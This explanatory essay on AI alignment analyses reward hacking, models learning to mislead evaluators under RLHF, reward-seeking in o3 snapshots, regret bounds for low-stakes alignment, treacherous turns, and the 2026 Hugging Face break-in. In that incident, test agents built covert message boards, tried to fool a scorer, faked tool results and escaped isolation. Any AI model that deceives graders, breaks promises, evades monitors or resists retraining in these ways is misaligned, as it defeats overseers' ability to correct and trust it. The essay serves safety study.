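*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* used real evaluators in two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests of their own. The evaluators' decisions could be compared with reliable answers, which came from people with no time limit in the first task and from a much larger set of tests in the second.

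The researchers trained the question-answering model with one of two reward models. The specific one had learned from people's judgements of arguments like these, and the general one from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

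| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the specific reward, evaluators' judgements became less accurate than random guessing. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

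Before training, the question-answering model's false arguments often contradicted themselves, sometimes supporting one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, they were consistent, and the invented evidence was more persuasive. The generated programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

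When the researchers trained models on the correct verdicts instead, accuracy improved and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and many wrong answers could pass the two easy tests used as a reward. The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss, because developers widely used that kind of data.

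### Raters who see only part of what happened

These evaluators had all the evidence but lacked the time to use it. Sometimes the evidence never reaches the evaluator. In the project that produced the simulated backflip, OpenAI's researchers also tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with people judging its attempts from video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

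In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the general case mathematically. They assume that raters choose according to a formula like Bradley–Terry, but apply it to what they believe happened. They prove conditions under which RLHF is guaranteed to produce a model that makes its results look better than they are ("deceptive inflation"), accepts worse results to make a good impression ("overjustification"), or does both.

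An invented example shows how training can reward both hiding errors and wasting effort on proof. An agent installs software, and a rater who sees only the log scores the result. A working installation is worth 1 and a broken one 0. The rater has learned that a log without errors means success 90% of the time, and so scores such a log 0.9. If the installation fails, the agent gets 0 when the log shows the errors and 0.9 when the agent suppresses them. If the installation works, the agent still gets only 0.9, but it can raise its score by spending extra time proving that everything worked. The extra time may reduce the job's true value to 0.95, but the rater is now certain of success and gives it the full 0.95.

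This rater reasons correctly from past experience but errs because training breaks the link between clean logs and working installations. Raters could learn to distrust clean logs, but they would then mark down honest agents too. Lang and colleagues also consider developers who know exactly what the raters can see and account for it. In some cases, these developers can work out the raters' values from the ratings. In other realistic cases, the ratings fit several different sets of values, and the developers cannot tell which is right, however much feedback they collect.

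### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public in 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on April 25. By April 27 the company had decided to change the model's instructions, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

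The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was the company's early assessment, not an experiment, so the buttons' share of the effect is unknown.

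User approval helped to train the model and then helped to justify releasing it, so a bias towards agreeable answers could pass through both stages. The new version generally did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the results from users were positive. OpenAI has since said that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when results from users are good.

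A user might enjoy any one flattering reply, but once enough people were using the model, the pattern across their conversations was obvious within days. The faults in the programs that passed every evaluator's tests would have taken longer to find.

### From exploiting mistakes to seeking reward

In all these cases, training could reinforce misleading behaviour even if the model had no notion of a grader. More recently, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model forms a picture of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A model may hack out of habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, and a reward-seeker may behave well when it believes the grader rewards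 good behaviour.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that follows its developers' wishes acts the same as one that follows the grader whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research compare this to an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent seemed to have learned to collect the coin, but it had learned to run right, and it kept doing so when somebody moved the coin.

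To separate the two, the researchers gave models false beliefs. Simply stating in a prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well, because capable models may suspect a test. Instead, they trained each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts describing a world in which, say, OpenAI's graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences swapped. If f is the feature in question, G the grader and D the developer, the measure of reward-seeking is

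$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G \text{ wants } f,\ D \text{ doesn't}) - \text{rate}_f(D \text{ wants } f,\ G \text{ doesn't})$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other one. The test must set the two preferences in conflict. In early trials that presented one preference at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style and adopted it, because it concluded that the leadership would want to comply.

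To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The researchers also measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

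They then tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during reinforcement learning for capability, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader over users or developers grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that graders reward honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports the same pattern in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

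The late snapshot broke its promise almost as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that graders reward task completion, so that belief changed little. The change came from the belief that graders reward honesty. The snapshot could behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed would earn a reward. These results don't show how the finished o3 behaved after safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding situations they tested. They also can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents about graders and those about other authorities influenced the results.

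Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from other models. An Anthropic monitor that reads a model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to extract information about hidden tests through its intermediate submissions. It had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up.

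Reward-seeking makes graders' mistakes more dangerous in one respect, because a reward-seeking model can work out what a new grader is likely to get wrong and exploit that on its first attempt. A model that has only learned particular tricks is limited to exploiting the mistakes it encountered in training.

### How far better graders can help

Developers can try to fix each mistake as they find it. During training, for example, an automated monitor can look for cheating and subtract reward when it detects it. But the monitor has blind spots too, and the selection calculation also applies to them. If the monitor catches nine out of ten kinds of cheating, the penalty removes those nine and leaves the tenth as the kind that earns the most reward. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for this reason, a monitor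 that is useful early in training may miss reward hacking later.

They propose letting the model learn from detected cheating, but only in a separate set of parameters that developers delete after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. So far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors. Hu and colleagues say that reward hacking has already caused real-world incidents.

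*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models may be cheating less, but the measured rate would also fall if they had learned to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

Christiano expects better graders to help only for the next few generations of models. How long that lasts depends on the pace of progress, which he expects to be fast. In a scenario from his Toronto lectures, reported by Gibbs, AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Christiano told Patel that the risk of AI taking over within the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers press ahead without precautions that would slow them down. According to Patel's summary, the hope is that AI systems will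 themselves find a lasting solution during a period of very rapid progress. Christiano would prefer to slow down now, which he says means not training bigger and smarter models while safeguards improve.

### Whether flawed feedback must teach deception

Evaluators will always make some mistakes, but training on their judgement won't necessarily produce deceptive models. Training favours deception only if deceiving an evaluator earns more reward than the alternatives.

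Suppose a model has failed at a task. It can admit this and earn nothing, or present the failure as a success. The evaluator catches the bluff with probability c, and the model then loses k points. Otherwise it gains 1 point. On average, a bluff earns

$$(1-c) - kc$$

which is negative whenever c is greater than 1/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, evaluators need to catch more than half of all bluffs to make honesty pay. With a penalty of 4 points, catching more than one in five is enough. So a far from perfect evaluator can, in principle, train an honest model. In practice, c has to be high enough for the most convincing bluffs the model can find, which may be much harder to catch than its average one. A large penalty also falls on honest mistakes, because evaluators often can't tell a bluff from an error.

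Task difficulty also matters, because training has more chances to reward bluffing when a model fails more often. A model that succeeds half the time fails fifty times as often as one that succeeds 99% of the time. The small models that became more persuasive without becoming more accurate often failed their tasks, and their evaluators were already approving 30% to 47% of the wrong answers. Stronger models would fail less often on the same tasks, but developers give them harder work, and they are probably also better at bluffing.

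Even when training rewards deception, it isn't settled what the model learns. A few rewards for misleading answers might teach it a narrow habit, such as sounding confident about history questions, or a general policy of doing whatever graders reward. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger judged in November 2025 that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", although all of them were trained on imperfect feedback. If he is right, flawed ratings don't inevitably produce a model with bad aims, though he was still very worried about future models.

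The o3 results suggest the opposite, since the preference for the grader grew with more reinforcement learning. They come from models without safety training, though, so a lot depends on whether safety training changes what a model is trying to achieve or only teaches it that graders currently reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for the second possibility, from an earlier experiment in which training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations much less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They also describe a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the hack. The model can then earn the reward without disobeying anyone, so training is less likely to teach it disobedience, although the method can still have unwanted effects.

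The plan in philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) depends on the same question. The first step is to make a model follow instructions on safe inputs, where it has no real opportunity to go rogue. The good behaviour then has to carry over to "dangerous inputs", where it does have one. Developers can collect as many ratings as they like on safe inputs, but they can't let a model try going rogue for real in order to rate the result.

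## Why a good average is enough for small decisions and not for critical ones

Developers have to anticipate dangerous inputs only if a mistake on one of them does lasting harm. When every decision is small, they can let a model make mistakes in real use, accept the damage, rate what it did and retrain it. In his 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour then matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

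Even with a model that has harmful aims, a setting is low-stakes if nothing the model can do before the next round of training would cause much damage. In particular, the model must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources.

When stakes are low, differences between the inputs a model trained on and those it receives in use are no longer a major difficulty. The model may behave badly for a while after the inputs change, but retraining on the new data corrects it, and because the stakes are low, the damage in the meantime is small. The developers' main remaining task is to find a good objective to train on. Christiano started with this half of the alignment problem because he could define it more precisely than the problem of handling catastrophes.

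### Adding up the loss, one decision at a time

Suppose an AI makes T decisions. U_t(y) is the expected utility, or how well things should turn out overall, if the AI gives output y at decision t and behaves in an aligned way ever after. The largest difference that any one decision can make is ρ:

$$|U_t(y) - U_t(y')| \le \rho \quad \text{for all } t, y, y'$$

The phrase "aligned ever after" means that the loss from each decision includes only damage that good decisions can't repair later. If an agent deletes a file, the loss is just the work of restoring it if there is a backup, but the full value of the file if there isn't.

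Let y_t be the AI's actual output and y*_t the output of an aligned model in the same circumstances. An AI that was aligned from the start would achieve U_1(y*_1). The real one achieves U_T(y_T), because no decisions remain after the last. The difference between them is called the regret. To break it into steps, Christiano uses the identity

$$U_{t+1}(y^*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t)$$

Both sides describe the same course of events, in which the AI gives y_t and is aligned from the next decision on. Adding up the gaps at every step therefore makes all the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

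$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\, U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t) \,\right]$$

For example, suppose that an aligned AI would score 100 over three decisions. The real AI's first decision lowers the best achievable score to 98. Its second is as good as the aligned AI's, and its third lowers the score by 3, to 95. The regret of 5 is the sum of the losses from the three decisions (2, 0 and 3), so training that reduces the loss at each decision reduces the total.

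### Why the total grows slowly

A model that never learned could lose ρ every time, or ρT in total. Continued training should reduce that loss, and the theory of online learning, which studies systems that learn while they act, gives a limit on how large it can be.

Let w_t be the model's parameters at decision t, w* those of the aligned model, and g_t the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes a step of size η the other way, so that w_{t+1} = w_t − ηg_t. The squared distance to the aligned model changes as follows:

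$$\|w_{t+1} - w^*\|^2 = \|w_t - w^*\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (w_t - w^*) + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2$$

If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, then the gap at decision t is at most g_t · (w_t − w*). A large gap thus makes the middle term large, and training moves the model a long way towards the aligned one. The model starts at some finite distance D, so it can't keep making large mistakes forever. If G is the size of the largest gradient, adding up all T steps gives

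$$\text{regret} \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}$$

The best step size is η = D/(G√T), which makes the right-hand side DG√T. G grows in proportion to ρ, so the regret is at most of order ρ√T.

This assumes that the model learns from each decision before it makes the next, but collecting ratings and retraining take time. Christiano writes k for the delay, counted in decisions, and aims to keep regret within O(ρk√T), where O hides constants such as D. He gives the argument for k = 1 and expects longer delays to work in much the same way. For constant delays, *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) supports a tighter limit. Developers could split the decisions among k learners that take turns, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. Each learner faces T/k decisions and has regret of about ρ√(T/k), for a total of about ρ√(kT).

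Suppose that each decision can gain or lose one unit, so that ρ = 1 and the value at stake is T units. With k = 100, and ignoring the constants, Christiano's bound gives:

| Decisions (T) | Largest loss (ρk√T) | Share of the value at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The total loss can keep growing, but it becomes a smaller and smaller part of what the AI is worth.

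However, a delay of 100 decisions is short. The coding agent in the earlier example makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, so its developers would have to turn new ratings into an updated model within about 53 minutes. If they retrained it once a month, k would be about 83,000, and the bound would exceed the whole value at stake for the first seven billion decisions. With the same monthly retraining, the tighter limit allows a loss of 29% in the first year.

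The bound is much weaker when the stakes are large. That agent's critical decisions can each do 1,000,000 units of damage. With ρ = 1,000,000 and k = 100, the bound for one year is 100 billion units, but the agent could do only about 11 million units of damage if it got every decision wrong, so the bound guarantees nothing. At the same rate of work, the bound would take about 83 million years to fall below the greatest damage the agent could have done in that time.

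### What the bound assumes

The argument requires a perfect objective, but nobody can calculate U_t exactly. The better of two decisions may depend on facts nobody will know for years. Christiano therefore settles for a model that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people can reasonably believe at the time.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, allow for an objective that is sometimes wrong. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use, and theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They suggest a bound with an extra term:

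$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\, \varepsilon' T)$$

Here ε′ is the share of cases the system still gets wrong once training has gone about as well as it can. With ε′ = 1%, ρ = 1 and k = 100, the two terms are equal at 100,000,000 decisions. After that, most of the permitted loss comes from the objective, because its term stays at 1% however long the system keeps learning. Buhl and colleagues are worried here about systematic errors.

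The proof also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Christiano thinks something similar probably holds for them. If training can't find the best parameters, he argues, this limits both aligned and misaligned models, and the fair comparison is with the best model training could have found. The argument works only if an aligned model isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one, but any solution to the alignment problem has to show that anyway. He calls this reasoning heuristic and says experiments could change his mind.

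Lastly, developers must be able to keep training the model for as long as they use it. A company that releases a model and leaves it unchanged for six months gets no benefit from the bound during that time.

### The coding agent's ten critical decisions

The coding agent faces about ten critical decisions a year. With 1 unit of damage for an ordinary mistake and 1,000,000 for a critical failure, two versions of it might compare like this:

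| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on ordinary decisions | none | 1% |
| Failures on critical decisions | all 10 | none |
| Accuracy | 99.999% | 99% |
| Damage per year | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

If agent A makes a thousandth as many mistakes as agent B but does a thousand times as much damage, a company that chose between them by accuracy would pick A, the more harmful agent.

The mean loss defined earlier, L(π), is 10 units per decision for A and 0.01 for B, so it would rank the agents correctly if developers knew it. But only about 1% of random samples of 1,000 decisions would include any critical decisions, and in the rest A would look perfect.

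Preference comparisons can also fail to show how large a loss is. A reward model fitted to them learns only how consistently people prefer one action to another. If 95% of raters prefer tidy code to messy code, and 95% prefer an intact database to a deleted one, the model learns the same reward difference for both, even though deleting the database does far more harm.

Efforts to raise the average can easily backfire here. Removing all of agent B's ordinary mistakes would save 10,000 units a year, but a rise of 0.1 percentage points in its failure rate on critical decisions would cancel that saving.

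### Harm that nobody can undo

Retraining after a mistake helps only if the mistake wasn't catastrophic. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Most online learning algorithms try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. This would be a terrible way to train a surgical robot, because some of the behaviours it tried could kill a patient.

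They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm and replace the sum of losses with a product. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at decision t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding it throughout is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t$$

An agent with a 99.9999% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each decision has only a 37% chance of avoiding it across 1,000,000 decisions. To have a 99% chance of avoiding it across all of them, the agent would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million per decision.

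The usual guarantee is far too weak for critical decisions. A regret of √T over T decisions allows the equivalent of 1,000 catastrophes in 1,000,000 decisions, even though the average per decision is only 0.1% and keeps falling. Plaut and colleagues instead require the total risk, beyond that of a human expert in the agent's place, to approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that this total must shrink as the planned number of decisions grows, so an agent meant for a longer job must take less risk over the whole job. The total can't shrink while the agent works, because past risks can't be taken back.

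Feedback is also much poorer, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened, and perhaps an occasional close call, but never how likely a catastrophe was. An agent that took nine reckless chances and got lucky each time has the same record as one that made nine safe decisions.

As a remedy, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a human mentor what to do. In general this fails. Even if the mentor always avoids catastrophe, in the worst case the agent either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause one. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the agent can be almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

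The assumption holds only if the measure of similarity counts wiping the backups as very different from deleting temporary files, however alike the two commands look. The agent also learns only to do as well as its mentor, so it can repeat the mentor's mistakes even when the guarantee holds.

### Steps that are harmless until the last one

Some harms come from a combination of decisions rather than any one of them. Suppose an agent postpones a backup, mutes an alert and widens its own access rights, all for plausible reasons, and then runs a faulty clean-up script. A reviewer might estimate the harm of each of the first three actions at 1 unit. Together, those three actions turn an ordinary bug in the script into a loss of 1,000,000 units.

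Christiano's sum still gives the right total, because it measures each gap in the circumstances that earlier decisions created. Since an aligned agent would restore the safeguards before running any script, the first three steps lose very little and the last loses almost everything. This makes ρ very large, so the bound is still true but useless for the reason already given. Evaluators who rate each action separately never see the large loss, so training doesn't teach the agent to avoid it.

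### A model that waits for its chance

A model can take a treacherous turn and still stay within the regret bound. It could act exactly as an aligned model would for 999,999 decisions and then do the most harmful thing it can. Its total regret would be ρ, all from that last decision, which is far below ρk√T. The bound therefore permits one disaster when a single decision can cause one.

If the model uses that one decision to stop its developers from retraining it, the delay k has no upper limit, so there is no bound on what follows. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails when the stakes are high. Developers could no longer rely on continued training and would need separate evidence that the model wasn't behaving well only until it could safely stop doing so. Even in a low-stakes setting, they say, a developer may have to show that the agent won't switch off its own retraining.

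### Copies that fail together

A company usually runs more than one copy of a model. Suppose it runs 1,000, each with a 1% chance of failing on any day, and a disaster happens if at least 100 fail on the same day. If the copies fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day and the chance of a disaster is practically zero. But the copies share the same parameters, so one kind of input could make them all fail. If that input turns up on 1% of days and they don't fail otherwise, the average is still ten failures a day, but a disaster happens about once every hundred days.

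The number of copies also affects k. If retraining takes a day, k includes every decision that all the copies make that day.

Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) considers the extreme case in which AI systems could take control from humanity together. It distinguishes coordination, in which the systems work together, from correlation, in which each seeks power for its own reasons at around the same time. Cutting off communication prevents only coordination, because a war, a natural disaster or the sight of another system's attempt could prompt many systems to seek power at once without communicating.

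### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, and it ran the tests without many of its usual safeguards. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up, and they found a way to leave one another messages through shared software.

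METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Of 533 already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined in. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They believed it would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort did not raise their scores.

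The more than 480 agents that joined within a short time did not fail independently. One internal research model drove most of the attack, and the agents read one another's messages and faced the same temptation. OpenAI describes an agent that had doubts about attacking a real company, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Other agents refused to take part. The evidence doesn't separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of sharing a message board.

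The harm was also more than the sum of the agents' separate contributions. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the other agents. METR found that this let the group reach milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

Correction took a long time. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
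|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the board, but they advise that the test needn't stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the shared software offline and removes the agents' access |
| July 7–8 | Tests resume, and agents build a new message board |
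| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to the break-in |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and an effective response. For part of that time, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, so in Christiano's terms k was very large.

Retraining also relies on accurate records of what the agents did. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool results agents had faked. These fakes were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but investigators can't be sure of finding more sophisticated ones.

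OpenAI was evaluating the models rather than retraining them as they worked, so the break-in did not test Christiano's bound. The incident may also make the models' behaviour look worse than it is in ordinary use. In later tests, OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure could become over 100 times rarer when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and set-up. Most of the damage was recoverable. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and keys, for instance, but nobody can undo the agents' download of four private code repositories.

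### Whether failures will teach enough

An optimist can point out that OpenAI survived this failure and learned from it. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, isolated its test environments better and extended its monitoring. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes help OpenAI correct failures sooner, which is what a low-stakes setting requires.

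Carlsmith supports part of this argument. He notes that being unable to learn from a failure isn't alarming in itself. Someone who drinks a bottle of water couldn't learn from the mistake if it were poisoned, but it almost certainly isn't. People have also succeeded at very difficult things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, because they had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. He says the worry with AI is that such practice may not work, because a model could hide its motives while the stakes are low.

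The months before the break-in also show that a visible failure doesn't always lead to the right correction. The July 5 repairs closed the security holes that OpenAI knew about, but left the agents just as willing to look for others. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and adds that there might not be another. Some mistakes would also be hard to learn from because they would damage our ability to learn, as when an AI sabotages the research meant to make its successor safe.

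### Lowering the stakes by design

Developers can reduce the harm from each failure before any occur. Suppose that the coding agent's engineers keep everything it deletes for 30 days, so that a deleted database can be restored at a loss of 1,000 units. Ten critical failures then cause a loss of 10,000 units, the same as agent B's ordinary mistakes, instead of 10,000,000. The engineers could also release the agent gradually, starting with one of the company's hundred databases, so that an early failure could destroy only a small part of the company's data.

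Buhl and colleagues design a research operation on this principle. An agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and then reset the data centre. They keep retraining the agent, and the paper has to pass repeated checks before anyone uses it. A separate copy of the model advises researchers in conversation but can't run code.

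The argument for safety then depends on the number of bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run and 1% of them, or ten, are bad in ways the checks miss. If it takes at least 50 bad actions to ruin the research without anyone noticing, one run isn't enough, and the reset stops the agent from building up 50 over five runs. The calculation doesn't require the agent to mean well, because it treats every uncaught error as the worst one possible.

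Buhl and colleagues list most of the gaps in this argument themselves. The agent might interfere with the reset, or separate runs of the same model might work towards the same end without communicating. Continued training might make the agent capable enough to do the same harm with fewer actions. Ten errors is also only an average, and if errors cluster, a single run could have more than 50. They assume that the system is only slightly superhuman and conclude that the argument isn't strong with present techniques. They expect the low-stakes assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. One of their proposals for such systems is to check possible actions before the agent carries any out.

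Most of what agents do may be low-stakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that AI agents took through its public interface, such as running code or sending messages. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions. That 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions, though few are likely to be critical, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Claude classified each action in isolation, so the figures can't show harm that builds up over several steps. Anthropic also warns that these averages can obscure the riskiest uses.

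Safety measures have drawbacks and weak points too. If deletions are delayed by 30 days, a customer who wants personal data erased today can't have that done. If the agent can change the delay, changing it becomes the critical decision. In OpenAI's tests, the agents got out through a service meant to give them controlled access to software.

### Small decisions that nobody understands

Low-stakes decisions can still lead to disaster, as Christiano's essay acknowledges. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision could do much harm there, but if people can't understand what the AI is doing, things can still get worse through many small changes, none of which looks wrong.

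The term ρε′T in the bound accounts for this too. Suppose that AI systems make 1,000,000 small decisions a year about a city's budget, and that 1% of them favour whatever improves the official statistics over what residents need. The city could reverse any one of these decisions. But after ten years there would be 100,000 of them, all biased in the same direction, and officials who relied on the statistics would have approved every one. Retraining the systems on the officials' ratings would make the bias worse, because the ratings would reward it.

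Carlsmith argues that slow failures are easier to avoid than fast ones, because people have more time to notice and correct each one. That is true when the problem is recognisable, as it was at Hugging Face once somebody looked. It is much less reassuring about the city, where officials would have ten years to find the pattern but no reliable measure that would reveal it. Buhl and colleagues hope that people are least likely to miss the most serious errors, so the errors they do miss might not matter much. They offer this as a plausible guess, and their safety case doesn't depend on it.

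## Why testing cannot rule out rare failures

When one failure can do lasting harm, developers need to know before release how often a model will fail. They can test it many times and count the failures, but if failures are rare, the count will usually be zero. A model that never fails in testing can still fail many times in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, because a model with any higher rate would have failed at least once more than 95% of the time:

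$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To show a rate below one in a billion, developers would need about three billion tests without a failure. If a person spent one minute checking each result, that would take 50 million hours, or about 28,000 working years. Typical test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, while models in use answer billions a day.

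A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the developers then retrain the model to remove the fault, they have a different model, so strictly speaking they have to restart the count.

The coding agent from the earlier example makes about ten critical decisions a year. To show that it fails on fewer than 1% of them, its engineers would have to watch it get 300 right in a row, which would take 30 years of ordinary work. They could stage critical decisions instead, but the result would depend on how closely the staged decisions resembled real ones.

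Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A single copy that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

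The two NASA researchers also asked whether finding and fixing bugs one at a time could reduce the testing time needed. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Each bug takes longer to find than the one before because it causes fewer failures.

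### Forecasting from the queries that come closest

A pass-or-fail test doesn't measure how likely a model is to answer a dangerous query. A model may refuse two such queries when tested, yet it might answer one of them once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a trillion. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set of queries.

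Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method converts it to a score, ψ_n = −log(−log p_n). A branch of statistics called extreme value theory gives reason to expect that, for large n, this score rises in a straight line with log n:

$$\psi_n = c + d \log n$$

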